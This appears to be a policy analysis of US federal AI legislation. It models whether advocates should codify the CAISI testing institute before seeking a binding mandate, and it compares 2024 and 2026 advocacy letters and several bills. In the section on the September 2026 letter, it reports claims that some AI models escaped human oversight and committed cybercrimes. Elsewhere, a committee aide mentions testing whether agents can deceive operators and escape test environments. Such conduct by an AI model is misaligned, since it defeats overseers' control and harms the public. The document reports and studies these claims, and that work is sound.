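- *W* is the number of years advocates spend on codification before they start seeking a mandate.

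The rates are constant, so an event that has not happened yet is as likely to happen next year as it was this year. A rate of 0.5 per year means a 39% chance within one year (1 − exp(−0.5)).

Suppose first that advocates seek a mandate immediately. Congress and dangerous AI are then in a race, and the chance that Congress passes the mandate first is *r* / (*r* + *h*). The law still has to take effect, and the chance that dangerous AI holds off for another *L* years is exp(−*hL*). Multiplying the two gives the chance that the mandate is in force in time:

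exp(−*hL*) × *r* / (*r* + *h*)

If advocates codify first, dangerous AI must also not arrive during the *W* years they spend doing it, which multiplies the result by exp(−*hW*). Codifying may also raise *r* if the institute is a stepping stone, or lower it if the institute is a substitute.

Let *L* and *W* both be 1.5 years. Without codification, *r* is 0.15, so the average wait for a mandate is nearly seven years. After codification, *r* is 0.45 if the institute is a stepping stone and 0.10 if it is a substitute. The table shows the chance that a mandate is in force before dangerous AI arrives.

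| | *h* = 0.05 | *h* = 0.2 | *h* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds of dangerous AI within | 14 years | 3.5 years | 17 months |
| Mandate first | 70% | 32% | 11% |
| Codify first, stepping stone | 77% | 38% | 11% |
| Codify first, substitute | 57% | 18% | 4% |

The left column roughly matches Erdil's median of 2040, if full automation is what makes AI dangerous. His 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 implies an annual rate of about 0.11, and Kokotajlo's figure implies at least 0.33. Christiano's one-in-three chance within a year implies about 0.4, so the right column is a little more pessimistic than his estimate.

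### What drives the results

Spending 18 months on preparation does little harm if timelines are long, because a mandate has a good chance of arriving in time whatever advocates do first. The delay is much riskier if timelines are short. At *h* = 0.5, tripling *r* roughly doubles Congress's chance of acting in time, from 23% to 47%, but there is only a 47% chance of completing the 18 months of codifying before time runs out, so the two effects almost exactly cancel.

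The stepping-stone route beats going straight for a mandate as long as *h* is below about 0.47, which means even odds of dangerous AI within 18 months. This threshold assumes that codification triples the rate. If codification only doubled it, to 0.30, the break-even point would be even odds within just under three years, and advocates with two-year timelines would do better to ask for the mandate at once.

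Advocates also can't know in advance whether the institute will be a stepping stone to a mandate or a substitute for one. At *h* = 0.05, codifying first would improve their chances of a timely mandate only if they were at least 61% confident that the institute would be a stepping stone. The threshold rises to 68% at *h* = 0.2, and at *h* = 0.5 even certainty would not be enough. The evidence from experiments and from cybersecurity policy doesn't justify much confidence either way.

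Codification may take longer than the assumed 18 months. If it took another 2.6 years, about as long as Congress has already spent on it, the stepping-stone route's chance at *h* = 0.5 would fall from 11% to 6%. At *h* = 0.05, the chance would still be 73%, slightly better than seeking the mandate first.

The delay before a mandate takes effect, *L*, does not affect which route is most likely to succeed, because at any given *h* it reduces the chances of all three by the same proportion. On short timelines, though, it greatly affects whether any route succeeds. At *h* = 0.5, a mandate that passed today with an 18-month delay would have less than an even chance of taking effect in time. Cutting the delay to three months, as in SB 53, would raise the mandate-first route's chance of success from 11% to 20%, while doubling the rate at which mandates pass would raise it only to 18%. At *h* = 0.05,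 doubling the rate helps more than cutting the delay. Advocates with short timelines should therefore push hard for early effective dates, and might accept a much narrower bill in exchange for an emergency power that takes effect at signing.

### How much would the institute have to be worth?

The example so far includes only the disasters that a mandate would prevent. A codified institute might also prevent some on its own, which could justify codifying first even if that delayed a mandate.

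In the table's worst case, *h* = 0.5 and the institute is a substitute for a mandate. Codifying first then lowers the chance of a timely mandate by about 7 percentage points, and there is a 47% chance that codification finishes before dangerous AI arrives. To make up for the lost 7 points, an institute codified in time must be worth about 15% as much as a mandate (0.072 / 0.472). At *h* = 0.05, the figure is 13%.

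Fifteen per cent is harder to reach than it sounds. If a mandate would prevent 60 disasters in 100, a codified institute would have to prevent nine that the present one would not. CAISI is already testing models without a statute and would probably continue for at least the next year or two. A better-paid staff might prevent some of the nine. If dangerous AI arrives in 2028, a guarantee that the office will exist in 2031 would not help.

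### What if advocates don't wait?

Advocates could also seek codification and a mandate together. In the simplest version, *W* drops to zero and nothing else changes. At *h* = 0.5, this roughly doubles the two codify-first figures, to 22% for a stepping stone and 8% for a substitute. At *h* = 0.05, they rise to 83% and 62%.

Those figures are too favourable to the stepping stone, because codification can't raise the chance of a mandate before the institute is codified. A fairer version keeps *r* at 0.15 for the first 18 months and changes it only afterwards.

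| | *h* = 0.05 | *h* = 0.2 | *h* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate only | 70% | 32% | 11% |
| Both, stepping stone | 80% | 43% | 15% |
| Both, substitute | 64% | 28% | 10% |

Seeking both now beats codifying first in every column, whichever kind the institute turns out to be. Compared with seeking only a mandate, seeking both gains about four points at *h* = 0.5 if the institute is a stepping stone and loses about one if it is a substitute. This assumes that working on two bills doesn't slow either one. If it lowered *r* during the first 18 months, some or all of the gain would disappear.

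### What the example leaves out

The constant rate of danger fits some forecasts badly. It implies that a quiet 2027 wouldn't change the estimate of later danger, whereas Kokotajlo would learn a lot from a year in which companies failed to automate AI research. He also expects the danger to be concentrated in the next few years. Advocates who share his view would lose more by waiting 18 months than the example suggests, because the wait would cover much of the period they fear.

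A frightening incident or a sudden jump in capability could lead Congress to pass a mandate within weeks, so *r* is likely to rise as dangerous AI gets closer. That improves the odds for every route. Advocates would benefit more if they already had a bill drafted, sponsors lined up and competent testers in place, and this preparation would help with both requests.

Besides making a mandate more likely, codification might shorten the delay before it takes effect. An agency with experienced testers can start enforcing a law sooner than one that has to hire them. If codifying the institute cut *L* from 18 months to nine, the stepping-stone figure at *h* = 0.5 would rise from 11% to 15%, and codifying first would again beat going straight for a mandate. This argument depends on codification bringing in staff whom CAISI would not otherwise have had.

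The example also assumes that all mandates are alike and work completely once in force. A disclosure law would be much weaker than a licensing law and is likely to pass sooner. The example counts only whether the law arrives in time, but a strong mandate might also reduce *h* by slowing development, which is what Kokotajlo wants it to do.

The president may matter more than any of these omissions. Trump has opposed a federal law, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers. If he vetoed every mandate, *r* would be close to zero until January 2029, and advocates would lose little by working until then on codification, which his science adviser supports. But his opposition may be weaker than it looks. Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If Trump would sign a mandate after the next serious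 incident, advocates who had put theirs aside until 2029 would have made a big mistake.

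## Can advocates pursue both at once?

Many advocates have asked for a permanent institute and binding rules at the same time, and by late 2026 some lawmakers wanted to combine the two in one law. Combining them is risky because Congress might keep the popular institute and drop the binding rules, or companies might share less with a testing office that can punish them.

### Who signed in 2024

The letter asking Congress to authorize AISI went out in July 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047. Some of the letter's best-known signers took opposite sides on the California bill.

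| Signer | Position on SB 1047 | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | For | Co-sponsored the bill |
| Encode Justice | For | Co-sponsored the bill |
| Future of Life Institute | For | Endorsed the bill and criticised the veto |
| Meta | Against | Argued that it would discourage companies from releasing open models |
| OpenAI | Against | Told Wiener that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models |

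Other signers are harder to classify. Amazon and Microsoft belonged to trade associations that fought SB 1047, but an association can oppose a bill that some of its members would accept. SV Angel, the investment firm that Ron Conway founded, also signed, and Astral Codex Ten later blamed Conway, among others, for the veto. Neither Google, which opposed SB 1047, nor Anthropic, which came to give it measured support, signed the July letter, so a company's view of the California bill did not reliably predict whether it signed.

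Meta and OpenAI signed on to support codification alongside two of SB 1047's sponsors five months after Wiener introduced the bill. This shows that a group could campaign for a mandate without losing its corporate partners on codification. It also counts against the simplest version of the trade-off, in which companies punish advocates of binding rules by refusing to work with them on anything else.

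The signatures are much weaker evidence about subtler trade-offs. Signing a letter takes little work, so a signature doesn't show how much staff time a group gave to each campaign. The two bills were before different legislatures, so they couldn't compete for the same committee's attention. Both campaigns also failed that year, so the signers' experience can't show that pursuing both works. The companies may have found the combination useful, because a federal institute gave them a reason to tell California to wait.

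The sponsors of SB 1047 weren't contradicting themselves by signing, since their own bill drew on AISI's guidance.

### The letter of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about a federal AI law (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The letter sets out three minimum conditions: the government, rather than AI companies, must set binding and enforceable safety standards; audits of AI models must be mandatory and independent; and Congress must leave states free to add their own rules.

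Two days earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The signers were therefore writing to a Senate in which some members already wanted a binding law, and they used their condition on state laws to warn that such a law could override those of the states.

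Only six of the 20 organisations had signed the July 2024 letter: Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute and Public Knowledge. No AI company or industry trade association signed this time. The new signers included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Daniel Kokotajlo signed as an individual, as did Alex Bores, who had lost his congressional primary three months earlier.

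The tone had changed as much as the membership. The 2024 letter said there was "no one better than American innovators" to explain which guidelines would be practical. The 2026 letter said that America's AI laboratories "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". It also described "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", though the 2024 letter had never mentioned catastrophe.

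The signers attribute the change mainly to that summer's events, citing a wave of incidents involving multiple AI agents, along with several whistleblowers' accounts. They say companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that some models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. They therefore want more examination of models before companies use them internally, as well as before public release. They call the laboratories' recent voluntary promises of transparency a step forward, but not enough without binding standards.

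These events help explain why the signers thought the Senate should act at once, but they can't fully explain why the groups wanted mandates. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode had sponsored a California bill for mandates in 2024, and in 2026 they asked Congress for the same kind of law. Americans for Responsible Innovation had changed its position more. It had helped lead the 2024 campaign for codification, and its president, Brad Carson, endorsed the Senate's codification bill again in 2026. By September, the group would accept a federal framework only if it included binding standards.

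The letter doesn't mention CAISI. Its signers may have seen no need to name an office in a statement of principles, but a government that sets safety standards needs people who can write them and test models against them. A sentence about CAISI would have shown senators that the groups still wanted the institute and saw it as part of a mandate.

The signers took a side on preemption, an issue that divided advocates. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* described safety advocates debating in late 2025 whether to strike a deal that allowed federal preemption. Dean Ball and Anton Leicht were among those who thought advocates should consider one. The signers ask Congress to preserve states' right to go further, but they also warn specifically against trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards. This leaves a little room for disagreement, because a signer tempted by a stronger federal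 law could emphasise the warning about weaker ones.

### Four proposals that build on the institute or go around it

Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who co-sponsored the Senate's codification bill, released a six-point framework on 7 October 2026. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes it as an evolution of her earlier work. The codification bill would have NIST's AI center develop voluntary testing standards. Under the framework, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test those models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm developers' compliance. Cantwell now wanted NIST to write rules that companies would have to meet, although its lack of regulatory power had been one of its attractions in 2024.

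A committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon might require national security expertise, while an outside tester might be good at finding out whether AI agents can deceive their operators and escape a test environment. Dividing the work this way would let CAISI concentrate on tests that outsiders can't easily run. But the framework has no legislative text, and the aide said later negotiations would decide how to enforce it. Civil and criminal penalties are both possible.

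The other three proposals are further along. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Lori Trahan had meanwhile revised the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced with Jay Obernolte in July. For these three bills, the table relies mainly on Hashim and colleagues, who give a start date only for the SAFE AI Act.

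| | Cantwell's framework | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets new powers | NIST, which would set standards | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary |
| Who tests models | Government and outside groups | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
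| Can the government block a release? | Undecided | Yes | Yes; every advanced model would need approval | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Not specified | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| When it would start | No date; no bill text | Not reported | Not reported | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| Backers | Cantwell (D) | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Jacobs and Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |

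The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the September letter's conditions. Under it, the government would write the standards and test models before developers used them internally, and states could set stricter rules. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so it fails the letter's first condition even though it would let the government stop a dangerous model. The MONITOR Act would go beyond the letter by requiring approval for every advanced model, though its effect would depend heavily on what developers had to prove to get approval.

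The bills also differ in what they would do with the existing institute. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI would gain mandatory powers, including the power to limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, so a single vote would both codify the institute and create a mandate. Under the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, private verifiers would do the testing, so CAISI's testers might matter less even as federal oversight grew. Advocates who back either of those bills and want CAISI to survive should ask the bill's sponsor what role CAISI would have.

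Schiff's own thinking shows how unsettled these designs are. In September, he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that one of the most promising suggestions was to put truly independent monitors inside AI companies, and he wanted a law requiring this of every company. By December, the House members' SAFE AI Act proposed putting government employees inside companies as evaluators, while Schiff's bill relied on independent organisations instead.

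None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a change from the summer. When Trahan and Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised its preemption and its lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. Trahan says they are still talking. His absence might have several causes, but it suggests that advocates may have gained better terms on state laws and lost the bill's most important Republican as a result.

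Maloy, a Utah Republican, praised the SAFE AI Act partly because it left her state room to write its own safeguards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Anthropic's head of federal affairs had argued that some lawmakers would accept an AI law only if it limited regulation elsewhere. One Republican's support isn't enough to pass the bill, but it shows that a Republican can use her party's own terms to defend an AI law that leaves states room to regulate.

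All these proposals will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January 2027, because unpassed bills expire with the old one. Cantwell could be chairing the Senate Commerce Committee again by then, now that Democrats have won control. Sponsors will have to decide whether to reintroduce codification separately, attach it to a mandate, or do both.

### When one group makes both requests

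It is easiest for a single group to ask for both, as the sponsors of SB 1047 did. The same staff can explain to a lawmaker why a mandate needs competent testers and notice when one bill would damage the other. For example, they would quickly see that H.R. 9363, the House codification bill, would stop a regulator from using what developers tell CAISI.

Advocates who pursue both risk sending a mixed message. A lobbyist who praises CAISI because companies trust a voluntary office will sound inconsistent when she later asks Congress to let that office punish them. A senator who wants to avoid mandates can agree to codify the office and go no further. Many lawmakers would sooner vote for a $20 million testing office than a licensing regime, and they may then expect the group to stop asking for more.

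Advocates can avoid part of this problem by saying that CAISI is useful because its staff know how to test dangerous models, which is true whether testing is voluntary or required. They don't have to praise NIST's lack of regulatory authority, as the 2024 signers did. Groups that want both codification and mandates should accept a smaller coalition for codification if the larger one requires them to argue against the mandates they want.

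Americans for Responsible Innovation has shown that a group can want codification without accepting whatever terms come with it. In June 2026 it opposed the Great American AI Act, which would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, because the bill also overrode state laws. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) had promoted that sum as an order of magnitude more than the center was getting. Opposing the bill probably lost the group some goodwill with the sponsors, but it made the conditions in the September letter more credible.

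### When groups divide the work

Advocates could instead specialise, with some groups working with companies and Republicans on codification while others press for licensing, audits and liability. Each lobbyist could then give one consistent message, and a company angry about a licensing bill would have less reason to walk out of talks about CAISI. The experiments on radical flanks give no reason to expect the bolder groups' requests to change support for codification much in either direction.

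Advocates have hardly tried splitting the two goals between separate organisations. In 2024 even the Center for AI Policy, whose model bill would have created a licensing agency, signed the letter in favour of a voluntary institute. The field is also small, and running separate organisations means paying for more managers and offices. Specialised groups might compete for the same few donors.

A more serious problem is that lawmakers can choose which advocates to listen to. If a group that works only on codification endorses a bill with weak duties and broad preemption, members of Congress can say that AI safety experts support the bill. Other groups may object, but they can't withdraw the endorsement. This fear is realistic, since advocates who shared many concerns about AI disagreed in late 2025 about which deals on preemption were acceptable.

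Anthropic's draft bill raised this problem, with a company as the moderate ally. Hashim warned that the bill could end the opportunity to pass AI policy and prevent stronger rules. Stanciuc said some advocates were "viscerally angry". Their anger had an effect because the text had leaked. Groups that divide the work should therefore agree in advance which terms they will all refuse to endorse, and share draft language with one another before Congress sees it.

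The September letter already contains most of those terms. Its signers could add that none of them will support a codification bill that preempts state safety laws or bars regulators from acting on an imminent danger.

Advocates could also divide the work less formally, by leaving the general case for codification to big technology companies and spending most of their own time on mandates. Those companies already want CAISI to exist, and they employ far more lobbyists than the safety groups do. Advocates would still need to read the codification bills closely, because companies have little reason to worry about whether a future regulator could use CAISI's findings. Without advocates' input, companies might lobby successfully for an office that future mandates could not use. A few days of work on the wording of a codification bill may do more for AI safety than months spent persuading lawmakers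 who already like CAISI.

### When one bill contains both

A combined bill needs only one place on the legislative calendar. It could fund testers before a mandate requires them, and supporters of CAISI might vote for binding rules that they wouldn't have supported separately. Under the SAFE AI Act, most duties would begin 18 months after enactment, without the second vote that codification alone would require. CAISI could spend that time hiring and preparing while the Commerce Secretary held emergency powers.

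Those 18 months would also give opponents time to campaign for a delay or repeal. Colorado postponed its law on algorithmic bias before it took effect, then replaced it with the milder one. A start date in a statute is more dependable than hoping Congress will return to the subject, but Congress can still change the date.

The bigger risk is that negotiators remove the binding part of a bill before it passes and keep its title, sponsors and new office. The sponsors of the Senate's 2012 cybersecurity bill gave up its binding part themselves, and the bill still failed. The AI bills could turn out worse for advocates if Congress makes CAISI permanent, drops the duties on developers and overrides state laws. The popular parts would then help pass a bill that advocates should oppose.

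Drafters can make such a trade harder by tying the parts of a bill together. If a bill has to contain preemption, the preemption could take effect only after developers have hired auditors and submitted their first reports, and lapse if the audits stop. That would also avoid the Great American AI Act's gap between preemption and federal duties. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". Linking the dates would be one way to move in that direction.

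Negotiators can still delete such clauses. The best protection is for advocates to announce their minimum terms early and be prepared to oppose a bill they once supported if it doesn't meet them. They will be tempted to give way late in a negotiation, after years of work, when a lawmaker offers them the institute and half of the audits, but giving way is more embarrassing when their terms are public.

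Attaching H.R. 9363 to a contested licensing proposal would also delay CAISI's codification if the House could have passed the bill by itself. But the bill had already stalled on its own, so advocates would give up less by combining the two than its unanimous committee vote suggests. Sponsors can instead introduce codification twice, once separately and once inside a mandate, and pass whichever moves first. The separate bill should then leave the mandate's enforcement powers intact.

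### Would companies still share their models?

CAISI's testers currently depend on developers' cooperation. Some developers have given them unreleased models with the safeguards turned down, which they can do knowing that CAISI has no power to punish them. If CAISI could block a release or recommend a penalty, their lawyers would probably want to review everything they handed over. Engineers who now explain a worrying result informally might start answering only the questions they had to.

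A mandate would solve part of this problem by making the main tests compulsory. It could require access to a model's weights, but it would be harder to make engineers point out, unasked, that a test had missed something. Losing that help would matter most where the government knows least, such as new capabilities that no one has written a test for.

Pressure can also increase cooperation. It may have done so in May 2026, when three more companies signed testing agreements amid reports of a mandatory review. This is only one episode, and the negotiations must have started earlier, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any talk of enforcement drives companies away. Companies could respond quite differently after a first penalty.

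American aviation regulators faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking pilots and others to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, and offered them some protection from punishment. Many were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons, and the FAA generally can't use a report to punish anyone unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

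The parallel suggests separating the people who learn about problems from the people who punish them. The original FRONTIER Act did something like this by giving enforcement to a new Under Secretary and leaving CAISI out. The SAFE AI Act would bring the two jobs much closer together, because CAISI would test models and set limits on developers, and the Secretary who oversees CAISI could block those developers' models.

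But the aviation system wouldn't fully work for AI. Thousands of pilots file reports, while only a few companies make frontier models, so removing a company's name would rarely hide its identity. And while a near-miss report helps prevent the next one, a test might show that a particular model is dangerous now, and officials would need to know which model it was to act.

That is why the confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363 is too broad to serve as the basis for a mandate. A combined law could instead let regulators use the results of every required test, and protect anything else a company chose to disclose unless it revealed an imminent danger of catastrophe. Companies would still worry about how officials would interpret that exception, but requiring the Secretary to explain each use to Congress would give companies some reassurance without preventing the government from acting.
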